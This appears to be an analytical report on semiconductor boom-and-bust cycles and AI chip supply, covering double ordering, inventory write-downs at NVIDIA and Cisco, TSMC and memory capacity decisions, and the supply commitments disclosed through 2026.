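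NVIDIA had a separate glut at about the same time. People had been buying its gaming graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency, and card makers and retailers had increased their orders. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2018, miners stopped buying and sellers were left with too many cards. NVIDIA's gaming revenue fell from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $0.95 billion in the next, a drop of 46 percent. Gamers had not cut their purchases that much, but NVIDIA was shipping fewer cards so that sellers could clear their stock. A year later its gaming revenue had recovered most of the loss.

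The sales during the boom were real, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence of how many graphics cards gamers wanted, because cryptocurrency miners were also buying them. Outsiders could hardly have learned this from NVIDIA's accounts. In 2022 the company paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, that it had failed to disclose how much mining had contributed to its gaming sales. Forecasters who extend a trend in shipments can therefore go wrong even when the count is accurate, if they don't know who is buying and why.

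### The shortage of 2020 to 2022 and the glut that followed

During the pandemic, demand for electronics rose while fires, storms and shutdowns disrupted factories. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* summarizes more than 150 responses that companies sent in late 2021. Buyers' median stock of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five. Median demand for these chips was as much as 17 percent higher than in 2019. Chip factories had been running at more than 90 percent of capacity since mid-2020, and respondents did not expect the shortage to end within six months.

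Those figures imply that honest buyers would have ordered far more chips than they were using. Suppose a buyer used 100 chips in 2019 and now uses 117 a year. Raising its stock from five days' worth to 40 takes about 11 more. If it does this within a year, it buys 128 chips, 28 percent more than in 2019, although its use has grown by only 17 percent. The next year it needs only 117 again, so its purchases fall by 9 percent. The industry's revenue fell by about that much in 2023. The match is partly a coincidence, since the survey concerned the scarcest chips and demand for phones and PCs did weaken. But the example shows that a glut of this size can happen without phantom orders.

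Seifert and Isaksson (2022) describe double ordering during the pandemic, and Arief describes successive rounds of panic ordering and double-booked factory capacity. Neither gives an industry-wide figure. One manufacturer told Seifert and Isaksson that it coped by comparing each customer's orders with past sales or with actual use further down the supply chain, and refusing orders that were far out of line. It could then give all its customers what they needed, and it gained market share.

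Many suppliers expected growth to continue. The Commerce Department cited industry forecasts that chipmakers would invest close to $150 billion in 2021 and more than that in 2022. Before 2021, they had never invested more than $115 billion in a year. In April 2022, IC Insights (2022) still expected shipments of integrated circuits, which exclude simple parts such as single transistors, to grow by 9.2 percent that year. By May 2023, TechInsights' *Total IC Shipments Forecast to Decline 4% in 2023* (2023) forecast a fall of slightly more than 4 percent for that year.

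Global chip revenue fell 8.2 percent in 2023, to $526.8 billion (Shilov, 2024). Sales were weak in the first half of the year while buyers used up their stocks, then recovered in the second. Memory prices fell hardest, and Gartner (2024) called the fall in memory revenue one of the worst in history. Memory makers responded by cutting investment. Unlike in 2001, sales of chipmaking equipment hardly changed, falling 1.3 percent from a record (SEMI, 2024).

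The industry total showed a moderate slump in 2023, which also hid the start of the AI boom and a steeper fall in the rest of the industry. Omdia estimated that NVIDIA's chip revenue more than doubled that year, to $49 billion. Subtracting NVIDIA's revenue from the industry total in 2022 and 2023 leaves a fall of at least 13 percent for all other companies, though this figure is approximate because it combines data from two sources.

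### NVIDIA's write-downs before the AI boom

NVIDIA had a glut of chips in 2022, shortly before the AI boom. Its gaming revenue fell by 57 percent in two quarters, from $3.62 billion in the quarter to April 2022 to $1.57 billion in the quarter to October. In August 2022 it took a charge of $1.22 billion for surplus inventory and purchase commitments. In November it took another charge of $702 million, mostly because it expected to sell fewer data center chips in China. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that month. In the quarter to July 2023, NVIDIA's data center revenue was $10.3 billion, 2.7 times as much as a year earlier.

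NVIDIA's total provisions for surplus inventory in fiscal 2023 came to about $2.2 billion, or 8 percent of revenue. Cisco's charge in 2001 was $2.25 billion, or 10 percent of revenue. The charges were similar, but Cisco's sales then stayed well below their peak for more than a year, while NVIDIA's more than doubled in the next fiscal year. An inventory charge is evidence that a company misjudged demand for particular products, but it is weak evidence of what demand will be for its other products, or for the same products a year later.

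In the fiscal year to January 2024, NVIDIA reversed $540 million of its provisions because it had sold some of the goods it had written down or settled purchase commitments for less than it had expected. It did not disclose how much of this came from sales.

### When output fell too

Companies rarely publish the orders they receive from customers, so the first column below uses equipment purchases, which are the closest public figure.

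| | Chipmaking equipment | Revenue | Physical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip industry, 2000 to 2001 | Orders −67%, sales −41% | −32% | Units −19%, silicon area −29% |
| TSMC, fourth quarter of 2000 to third quarter of 2001 | – | −50% | Share of capacity in use −61% |
| Cisco, January to July 2001 | – | −36% | – |
| Chip industry, 2018 to 2019 | – | −12% | Units −8%, silicon area −7% |
| NVIDIA gaming, October 2018 to January 2019 | – | −46% | – |
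| Chip industry, 2022 to 2023 | Sales −1% | −8% | Units about −4% (forecast), silicon area −14% |
| TSMC, 2022 to 2023 | – | −9% | Wafers −22% |
| NVIDIA gaming, April to October 2022 | – | −57% | – |

Across the industry, revenue fell 1.5 to 2 times as much as the number of chips. This gap is smaller than stories of collapsing prices might suggest. In 2001 and 2019, lower volumes accounted for more than half of the lost revenue.

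Unit counts are also a crude measure of output because they give a tiny sensor the same weight as a processor. IC Insights found that sensors, optical parts and other simple devices make up more than two thirds of all units. Silicon area avoids this problem, and it makes the slumps look worse. Area fell by 29 percent in 2001, almost as much as revenue, according to Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002). It fell by 14.3 percent in 2023, considerably more than revenue, according to SEMI (2024).

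Chipmakers bought 1.45 billion square inches of silicon in the last quarter of 2000, according to *SEMI Reports Decline in Silicon Wafer Shipments* (2001). By the third quarter of 2001, purchases had fallen 43 percent, to about 820 million. Monthly chip revenue in September 2001 was 44.6 percent lower than a year earlier, according to Vision Systems Design's *Sales in worldwide semiconductor markets expected to grow in fourth quarter* (2001). On these figures, physical activity fell about as much as revenue.

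But chipmakers can buy less silicon while they sell chips from stock, so silicon purchases exaggerate the drop in chips reaching customers, as do other figures from far up the supply chain. Silicon purchases also recovered quickly at first. By the third quarter of 2002 they were 53 percent higher than a year earlier, though still 13 percent below the peak, according to Vision Systems Design's *Silicon shipments slip slightly in third-quarter 2002* (2002).

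TSMC's records are harder to reconcile with the idea that output holds up. Its *2001 4th Quarter Results* (2002) show that the company used 105 percent of its rated capacity in the last quarter of 2000 and 41 percent in the third quarter of 2001. Its revenue halved over those nine months, so unless its capacity grew by more than about 28 percent, its output fell by a larger percentage than its revenue.

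Shipments fell again in 2023. TSMC's *Letter to Shareholders* reports a drop from 15.3 million wafers to 12.0 million, or 22 percent. Revenue in dollars fell by only 8.7 percent because average revenue per wafer rose by 16 percent. TSMC had also kept expanding, and could make 16 to 17 million wafers in 2023, about 6 percent more than the year before, but it sold only around 73 percent of that. An estimate of TSMC's output based on its capacity would have been almost exactly right in 2022 but nearly 40 percent too high in 2023. TSMC shipped 12.9 million wafers in 2024, when it had planned for 13 to 14 million.

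Memory makers and TSMC probably behave differently because of how they sell. One company's standard memory chip can replace another's, and a memory factory costs almost as much to run half empty as full, so its owner tends to keep producing and accept a lower price. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs and can't sell them to anyone else. When a customer has too many chips, it stops ordering, and TSMC makes fewer wafers without cutting its price much.

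AI chips resemble TSMC's other products in this respect. NVIDIA or Google would have little reason to keep buying processor wafers for chips it could not sell. If demand for AI compute fell, chip designers might cut prices to sell existing chips, and those chips would still add to the compute stock, but new production could fall quickly. The 2019 memory cycle, when output held up well, is therefore a poor model for processor production.

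Even so, TSMC's wafer count is a bad measure of compute. Chips made with its most advanced technologies, 7-nanometer and newer, brought in 53 percent of its wafer revenue in 2022 and 58 percent in 2023. Applying those shares to total revenue gives about $40 billion in both years. Nearly all of the decline was in older technologies, which AI processors do not use. Total silicon area is a bad measure for the same reason. Chipmakers bought 12,973 million square inches of silicon in 2025, 12 percent less than in 2022 (SEMI, 2026), while the AI compute sold each quarter grew roughly threefold a year.

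### How often booms end this way

These episodes are not all separate evidence, because NVIDIA's 2018 glut overlapped with the memory slump and its 2022 charges were part of the wider glut. That leaves three industry slumps, in 2001, 2019 and 2023, with different causes. People also remember these episodes because they ended badly. A boom in which the orders were real leaves no write-off and attracts fewer articles, so a list of famous episodes will make over-ordering look more certain than it is.

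According to IC Insights' *IC Unit Shipments Forecast to Display First-Ever Back-to-Back Decline* (2020), stockpiling contributed to surges in integrated circuit shipments in 1984, when they grew by 50 percent, and in 2000, when they grew by 27 percent. Shipments fell the next year both times. Total chip shipments also grew by 25 percent in 2010, the second-highest rate in more than four decades, but integrated circuit shipments did not fall until 2012. The 2010 surge was partly a rebound from the financial crisis. Three surges are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that shipments don't always fall the year after a surge.

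IC Insights counts five years in which shipments of integrated circuits fell: 1985, 2001, 2009, 2012 and 2019. That is about one year in eight over the four decades to 2019. If each year carried the same independent risk, a five-year forecast period would have about an even chance of including a decline. But at least one of the five declines, in 2009, had little to do with over-ordering. IC Insights found no large excess of stock beforehand and blamed the recession.

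Predictions of a slump can be wrong too. In spring 2020, IC Insights forecast that shipments would fall for a second year in a row, which had never happened before. Shipments rose that year and in each of the next two.

Orders for AI chips in 2023 looked excessive but were not. Much of the industry was working through stock that customers had over-ordered, and TSMC was shipping a fifth fewer wafers, yet several customers were asking TSMC for more of its CoWoS packaging for AI chips. Because a shortage had just turned into a glut, forecasters had good reason to suspect double ordering again and to expect some of those orders to disappear once TSMC expanded.

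By outside estimates, TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity in 2024, and the big American designers were using nearly all of it in early 2025, until memory ran short. A forecast that discounted the 2023 orders by 30 to 47 percent, the cancellation rates found for chipmaking equipment, would probably have been too low. Some customers may still have ordered more packaging than they needed, but TSMC could not have filled every order at once, so nobody learned whether those customers would have cancelled the excess.

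## Why new chip factories arrive late

TSMC expanded its packaging capacity quickly after the AI orders of 2023, but it was much slower to build fabs. As Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out, TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had started the AI boom. Memory makers had also cut their investment. By 2026, designers could not get enough advanced wafers or memory to make all the AI chips that customers wanted.

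Phantom orders can lead a forecaster to expect too much compute. Late factories at first have the opposite effect, because current capacity and shipments understate how much compute customers would buy. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap. The world's capacity to serve tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, was growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand seemed to be growing about 10-fold.

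### Why a chipmaker waits

Building a new chip plant puts a very large amount of money at risk. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that Samsung and SK Hynix plan to spend more than $500 billion on four new plants in South Korea. Stratechery notes that nearly all the costs of a contract chipmaker such as TSMC come from its plant and equipment. Those costs therefore hardly fall when customers stop ordering.

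Suppose a factory would make a profit of $10 billion over its life if the orders behind it are real, and a loss of $12 billion if they disappear. Building is worthwhile on average if the chance that the orders are real is above 55 percent. But the chipmaker could also wait a year to find out. Suppose waiting reduces the profit to $7 billion if the orders are real, and avoids the loss if they aren't. If p is the chance that they are real, the expected profits in billions of dollars are:

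- build now: 10p − 12(1 − p)
- wait a year: 7p

Building now is better only if the probability that the orders are real is above 80 percent. A chipmaker that is 70 percent sure they are real expects to make $3.4 billion by building now and $4.9 billion by waiting, so it waits. Its customers then have too few chips for at least another year, although their orders were probably real.

Binding contracts and competition can both change this decision. If customers agree to cover $8 billion of the loss, the threshold falls from 80 to 57 percent. Without such contracts, if a rival would take some of the business, so that waiting costs $6 billion of profit instead of $3 billion, the threshold falls to 67 percent. In either case, the chipmaker that was 70 percent sure would build.

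### A cycle with a three-year delay

In the next example, a factory adds capacity three years after work on it starts. Demand jumps from 100 to 160 units in year 2 and stays there. Chipmakers distrust the new orders for a year. After that, they start enough factories each year to close half the current gap between demand and capacity, ignoring what they and their rivals are already building.

| Year | Demand | Capacity | New capacity started |
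|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 160 | 100 | 30 |
| 6 | 160 | 130 | 15 |
| 7 | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| 8 | 160 | 190 | 0 |
| 9 | 160 | 205 | 0 |

The shortage lasts five years, and then capacity exceeds demand by 28 percent. Waiting in year 2 makes the shortage a year longer without preventing the glut, which comes from ignoring the factories under construction. Players in the beer game made the same mistake when they ignored goods they had already ordered.

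A forecaster who extended the trend in capacity would first predict too little and then too much. In year 5, after years of flat capacity, the forecast for year 8 would be 100 units, but actual capacity will be 190. In year 8, with capacity growing by 30 units a year, the forecast for year 11 would be 280, but actual capacity will be only 205.

Growing demand would absorb the surplus and could then bring back the shortage. If demand grew by 10 percent a year after year 7, it would exceed capacity in year 10. Chipmakers would have started no new factories in years 7 to 9, so no new capacity could arrive before year 13.

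### Memory investment after 2022

In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the memory chip maker SK hynix announced that it would cut its investment by more than half in 2023. Memory supply was running ahead of demand at the time. The Newsmen reported that the cut would fall evenly on infrastructure and equipment. Micron planned to cut its investment by more than 30 percent, according to a news report on the website of Yole Group, a market research firm.

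The cuts were reasonable at the time. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®* put memory inventory at 31 weeks' worth in early 2023. It describes a return to normal conditions by 2024, followed by a major shortage of DRAM, the standard working memory that manufacturers also stack to make HBM.

An analyst in the Yole Group report expected SK hynix's cut to affect output after about six months. A decision not to start new buildings affects output years later. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, March 2026) reported that memory makers were short of cleanroom space, the dust-free factory floor where chipmaking tools stand. Samsung had delayed a plant at Pyeongtaek during the slump and now plans to start mass production there in late 2028.

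Willy Shih, who teaches supply chain strategy at Harvard Business School, recalls speaking with a memory executive roughly three years before the shortage. The industry was losing money, and the executive was waiting for the right point in the cycle to start building a fab. In *Wall Street thinks memory is AI's golden ticket* (Roytburg, 2026), Shih says the right time to start was when they spoke.

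The cuts probably don't explain the whole shortage. HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, so the AI boom would have strained supply even if memory makers had kept to their earlier plans.

Memory makers are now expanding quickly, and forecasts differ on when supply will catch up. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and to last through 2028 (Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). In October, Samsung and SK Hynix still expected it to last for years (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). But memory makers benefit when customers believe this and sign long contracts. The consultancy Sigmaintell expects the gap to narrow significantly in 2027, with a possible market pullback in 2029 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*). Some investors worry about a glut as early as 2028 (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a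 glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Howell (2026), writing for CSIS in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, also notes the risk of future overcapacity.

Shih expects the usual crash, with the "same cycle, except bigger amplitude", but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider® AI semiconductors HBM Memory market* argues that memory is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not a commodity. Samsung is also moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. The agreements should make Samsung more willing to build, but they could make a later surplus larger if customers have overestimated their needs.

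Counterpoint Research's *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38* forecasts that DRAM capacity will grow 50 percent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 percent a year, and warns of double ordering. That growth is slow compared with recent growth in AI compute, so a glut by 2028 seems unlikely unless AI demand slows sharply or buyers have been hoarding a lot of memory. If a glut arrived while AI demand was still growing, memory would no longer limit the supply of AI chips, and forecasts based on the memory-limited growth of 2026 would be too low.

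### Have chipmakers been too cautious?

The dispute over caution is mostly about TSMC. It spent $30 billion on plant and equipment in 2021 and planned to spend $40 billion to $44 billion in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Throws Down a $40B-$44B Gauntlet*. It later cut that plan. Stratechery reports that spending rose 37 percent in 2025, to $41 billion, which implies that in 2024, well into the AI boom, TSMC spent about $30 billion, roughly the same as in 2021.

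Ben Thompson of Stratechery accepts that this was rational for TSMC but argues that it moved the risk to the cloud companies. If TSMC builds too little, they lose the revenue that more chips would have earned them. TSMC has little reason to take the risk back, because its customers have no other supplier to turn to. Thompson concludes that only real competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC build much more, which fits the lower threshold in the example above.

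When asked in January 2026 whether AI demand was real, TSMC's C.C. Wei said he was "very nervous" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". He had spent three or four months checking demand with TSMC's customers and with those companies' own customers.

Two analysts interviewed for Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain* explain why chipmakers are wary of adding capacity. Ben Bajarin of Creative Strategies said chipmakers remember earlier busts and don't want capacity they can't use seven or eight years later. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein said customers hoard chips and order twice when lead times stretch, and that chip managers' actual visibility of demand is "precisely zero".

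TSMC's caution in 2023 is fairly easy to defend, since its factories had plenty of spare capacity that year. More fabs probably would not have helped AI much before 2026 either, because packaging and then memory limited the output of AI chips. Its caution in 2024 is harder to defend, because AI demand had by then lasted long enough for TSMC to double its packaging capacity, and fabs started that year could have opened in 2026 and 2027, when wafers were short.

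TSMC has since become bolder. Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* reports that the company has closed old production lines to make room for advanced ones, even though old lines are very profitable once it has written off their cost.

Memory makers may also be expanding slowly on purpose to keep prices high. Three companies control about 95 percent of the global memory supply, according to CSIS, and all of them profit from high prices. Saleem (2026), in *SK hynix May Add Just One-Sixth Of Its Planned New Memory Capacity*, suggests that SK hynix's slow schedule could help the plaintiffs in a price-fixing lawsuit. But Saleem also writes that Samsung and SK hynix will need a decade of continuous work to bring their largest new sites fully online, so the schedule is weak evidence of collusion. If memory makers are holding back on purpose, high prices will bring less new capacity than in past cycles, and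 a glut is less likely.

### How lead times grow with scale

AI developers and their investors have reasons to wait too. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI argued that investors would not pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They would expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns before paying for the next stage. Each stage would take longer than the last because it would require slower kinds of construction:

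| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a fab significantly | $30 billion | 2 years |
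| Building a new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing about 2.2x a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the longer lead times to delay it until around 2035.

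Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so the lead time itself would grow by less than two years. The delay reaches five years only because Epoch AI assumes that investors pause to see results at each stage, so the waits add up. If investors commit to the next stage before the last one is finished, the delay should be much shorter.

Epoch AI acknowledged several weaknesses in its argument. It wrote that lead times might grow by only 4 months per tenfold increase "instead of 8 months", although its main estimate was about a year. Developers can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Better forecasts of economic returns could let investors decide sooner, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Because the argument applies to a developer's total compute,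 the largest training runs could also keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if they took a larger share of it.

So far, spending has not slowed. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025 and planned to spend about three times as much, $50 billion, in 2026. The largest cloud companies' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, almost exactly the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected from the earlier trend.

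OpenAI could grow this fast partly because other companies had already gone through the long lead times. It rents most of its compute from cloud companies, one of which told TSMC that it had started planning its power supply five or six years earlier. OpenAI has also been taking a larger share of the world's compute, which doesn't require new fabs. Its share can't keep rising indefinitely, so its growth so far is only weak evidence against a slowdown later in the decade.

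There are some signs of a slowdown. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but expected no site to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Cottier expected growth to return to the earlier trend after that, so this looks more like a pause than a lasting slowdown. Money may become a tighter limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

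### What the next two years' output depends on

Long lead times make near-term supply easier to forecast. Global AI chip output over the next one to two years depends mostly on plant and equipment that chipmakers have already ordered. Wei said that TSMC's capital spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and only a little in 2027, and was meant to supply 2028 and 2029. Even when the building already exists, ASML's machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, and Epoch AI allows about two years in total for installing them and reaching good output. If customers doubled their orders tomorrow, output in 2027 would therefore hardly change.

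AI chip output can still grow faster than total capacity, because chipmakers can take capacity from other products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. That shift alone would increase AI's supply of these wafers by about 45 percent, but going from 86 to 100 percent would add only another 16 percent. A forecaster who extends the growth of 2026 and 2027 without accounting for this limit will expect too many chips in 2028, unless new fabs make up the difference.

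Memory makers have less room to do this. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal, in bits, to nearly 80 percent of 2026 HBM demand. Because HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity per bit, the freed capacity would make only about 27 percent more HBM. They expect shipments to fall by only 10 to 15 percent.

For forecasts two to about four years ahead, a forecaster can learn more from factories under construction than from past growth. In the example of the three-year delay, a forecaster in year 5 could have added the 90 units of capacity under construction to the existing 100 and predicted year 8's capacity exactly. Real construction schedules are less reliable, and chipmakers can leave a finished building empty if demand falls before they install the tools. Capacity is also only an upper limit, and output can fall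 well below it if demand weakens, as TSMC's did in 2023.

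## What the AI chip supply chain disclosed from 2024 to 2026

Between the end of 2025 and July 2026, TSMC nearly doubled its estimate of the chipmaking equipment it would need, but raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth only from almost 30 percent to slightly above 40 percent. NVIDIA's supply commitments more than tripled between April and October 2026, while its quarterly revenue rose by 42 percent. The bullwhip effect would produce gaps like these, but growth and longer contracts can explain most of them without phantom orders. By the fall, neither company's figures showed much sign of the unsold goods that ended earlier booms.

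### TSMC's equipment estimate

Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, described the estimate of the company's equipment demand at a trade show in September. By July, the estimate had risen to 1.9 times its level at the end of 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Equipment Demand Reportedly Jumps 90% in Just Over Half a Year* (2026). Press accounts disagree about the first quarter. Park (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, puts it at 1.25 times the end-of-2025 level, which would mean that the estimate rose faster afterwards, while Lin (2026), in *AI需求增速30年未見！台積電設備需求半年暴增90％*, puts it at 1.5 times, which would mean that the rise was already slowing.

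TSMC's guidance rules out Taipei Times's (2026) reading of the 90 percent as an increase in the company's total spending. In January, TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026. On the July call, it raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion, about 15 percent more at the midpoint, and Wei said that higher tool prices accounted for part of the increase. In October, the company raised its 2026 sales growth forecast again, to 44 percent, but left the spending plan unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

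Spending rose much less than the estimate partly because new machines can take more than a year to arrive, so spending on many of the extra ones will appear in later budgets. TSMC also had trouble getting machines. In June, Wei said that equipment for advanced chips was scarce and that toolmakers blamed a component shortage (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). Quarterly spending is an even worse guide to need. *台积电法说会*, Zhang's account of the October call, reports that spending fell 12 percent in the third quarter, from $15.7 billion to $13.8 billion, although TSMC's revenue rose 16 percent.

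The accelerator effect could explain much of the 90 percent, because TSMC's equipment needs depend on how much capacity it wants to add. The table excludes the replacement of old machines.

| Assumption | Planned yearly growth at first | Planned yearly growth later | Equipment needs at first = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity grows as fast as TSMC's revenue forecast | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| TSMC also closes a 30% shortfall over three years | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
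| TSMC also closes a 50% shortfall over three years | 30% | 57% | 1.9 |
| Capacity growth starts from its historical rate | 7% | 13.3% | 1.9 |

The first row uses the forecast of almost 30 percent from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC forecasts 2026 sales to grow almost 30%, capex to expand* (2026) and the July forecast. On its own, this change accounts for about a third of the increase, or would account for about half with October's 44 percent. Revenue is a rough substitute for capacity, since it also rises when TSMC charges more per wafer, and equipment ordered in 2026 is mostly for output in later years.

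The next two rows account for catching up with unmet demand. An analyst on the July call said that investors assumed demand for TSMC's 3-nanometer and newer technologies was 30 to 50 percent above supply. Wei did not give a number but called the gap "very big". If TSMC first planned only for growth and later decided to close a gap of this size as well, its equipment needs would rise by most or all of the 90 percent.

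Phantom orders could inflate this part of the estimate, because TSMC has to judge the shortfall from what customers ask for. If the apparent shortfall is 50 percent but a third of it is not real, TSMC's needs would be 1.7 instead of 1.9, and false demand would account for about a fifth of the increase.

Park (2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* that TSMC's total capacity has historically grown at a mid-to-high single-digit rate each year, and the last row starts from that rate. Raising growth from 7 to 13.3 percent would require 1.9 times as much equipment but leave TSMC with only 6 percent more capacity at the end of the year than 7 percent growth would, so the 1.9 is not a prediction of chip output.

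Even steady growth in AI could have raised the estimate. TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82 percent a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. If that growth continues and other wafers stay flat, the number of machines TSMC must add grows at the same rate. An estimate that always covered the same length of time ahead would therefore rise by about 40 percent in seven months. It isn't clear whether Hou's estimate works this way or covers a fixed period.

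These explanations overlap, so a forecaster can't add them together. They can account for the estimate without phantom orders, but they don't rule out phantom orders.

TSMC may also be exaggerating. Its estimate plays the same role for toolmakers as the soft orders that another chipmaker placed around 2000 and canceled 47 percent of the time. Because tools are scarce, TSMC has a reason to ask for more than it needs. There is no evidence that it did, and the number of factories it is building suggests that much of the need is real. Hou counted nearly 20, compared with four or five at a time in the past.

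### NVIDIA's supply commitments

NVIDIA's commitments to suppliers grew even faster than TSMC's equipment estimate. These commitments are best compared with NVIDIA's cost of sales rather than its revenue, because about three quarters of its revenue is gross profit. The last column shows how many quarters the commitments would last if cost of sales stayed at that quarter's level.

| Quarter ending | Supply commitments | Cost of sales | Quarters covered |
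|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $50 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

The April and July figures come from NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. The cost of sales for both Octobers can be calculated from the revenue and gross margins NVIDIA published in November 2026, and Shilov reported the $390 billion figure. If all four totals cover the same kinds of contract, most of the year's growth in commitments came from longer contracts. Cost of sales nearly doubled, while the period the commitments cover became four times as long.

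In August, NVIDIA also disclosed when the $279 billion would fall due: $92 billion in the six months to January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028 (the year to January 2028), $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and $12 billion in later years. Two thirds of the total was therefore for goods or capacity more than six months away.

NVIDIA's commitments for fiscal 2028 look modest beside its plans. Kyal (2026), in *Nvidia postQ*, reported that in August the company expected revenue to grow by about 70 percent in fiscal 2028, while analysts had expected 44 percent. Shilov reported that NVIDIA had raised its forecast by November. If revenue is $130 billion in the quarter to January 2027 and margins stay about the same, growth of 70 percent would bring NVIDIA's cost of sales in fiscal 2028 to around $180 billion. As of July, it had committed to purchases worth about half that amount.

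The commitments for the six months to January are much larger relative to sales. On the same assumption, NVIDIA's cost of sales for those months would be about $62 billion, which is $30 billion less than it had promised to buy. As sales grow, NVIDIA would need about $12 billion of that difference to keep inventory, which was $31.6 billion in July, at the same number of days' sales. The rest could be payments for capacity, goods that arrive late, or stockpiling. If NVIDIA reports inventory close to $60 billion for the end of January, stockpiling will look more likely.

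Over a longer period, NVIDIA could use what it has ordered without any growth in sales. At the October quarter's rate of sales, it would use $292 billion of goods and services in the ten quarters to January 2029. In July, it had committed to buy $267 billion for that period. The larger commitments of October would last a little over three years at the same rate, or almost seven years if sales fell by half. NVIDIA is therefore betting that the current level of sales will last for several years.

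This calculation treats all supplies as interchangeable, which they aren't. NVIDIA attributed the $160 billion increase in its commitments between April and July mainly to memory, but did not publish a total for memory. Suppose memory made up three quarters of the commitments in October but only half of the cost of sales. NVIDIA would then have about five years' worth of memory on order at its current rate of use. It might use that memory sooner, because newer chips need more of it. Even so, a surplus could appear in memory well before it appeared in the total.

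To estimate the number of chips from these contracts, a forecaster would also need the price and amount of memory due each year, but NVIDIA has disclosed neither.

### Hoarding of wafers, memory and chips

NVIDIA began reserving scarce parts before most of its rivals. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that the company secured large volumes of 4- and 3-nanometer wafer capacity, CoWoS packaging, HBM and substrates. Google was slower to secure some components, and the resulting shortages limited the growth of its products. Taipei Times reports that MediaTek, a smartphone chip designer that also works on AI chips for cloud companies, has asked TSMC and the packaging company ASE for more capacity through 2029.

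Early reservations mostly change who gets the chips. Suppose there is enough memory for 100 chips. If NVIDIA reserves memory for 70 and Google for 30, the world still gets 100 chips, provided each company has the other parts it needs. But if each has only enough wafers for 50 chips, NVIDIA will make 50 and Google 30, leaving NVIDIA with unused memory for 20 chips and Google with unused wafers for 20.

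Suppliers can reduce this waste. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance the supply of wafers for different types of processor. The companies could also trade surplus parts or adjust later orders, so mismatched reservations are more likely to delay chips than to prevent companies from making them.

Reservations can also increase future supply by giving suppliers the confidence to build. Under its agreement with NVIDIA, the substrate maker Kinsus plans to increase its capacity dedicated to NVIDIA to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, with the full increase due a year later. This is faster than 70 percent annual growth would require, but NVIDIA has other substrate suppliers and may be giving Kinsus a larger share of its business, and larger chips need larger substrates.

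Stockpiled memory has a different effect because the parts already exist. If a company stores HBM that another company could have used immediately, the world makes fewer AI chips now and more later. NVIDIA's inventory shows little sign of this up to July. It rose by $5.8 billion in a quarter, but only $1.2 billion of that came from the increase from 115 to 119 days of sales. NVIDIA said it was preparing to introduce Vera Rubin. This figure would not include memory that customers or server makers hold.

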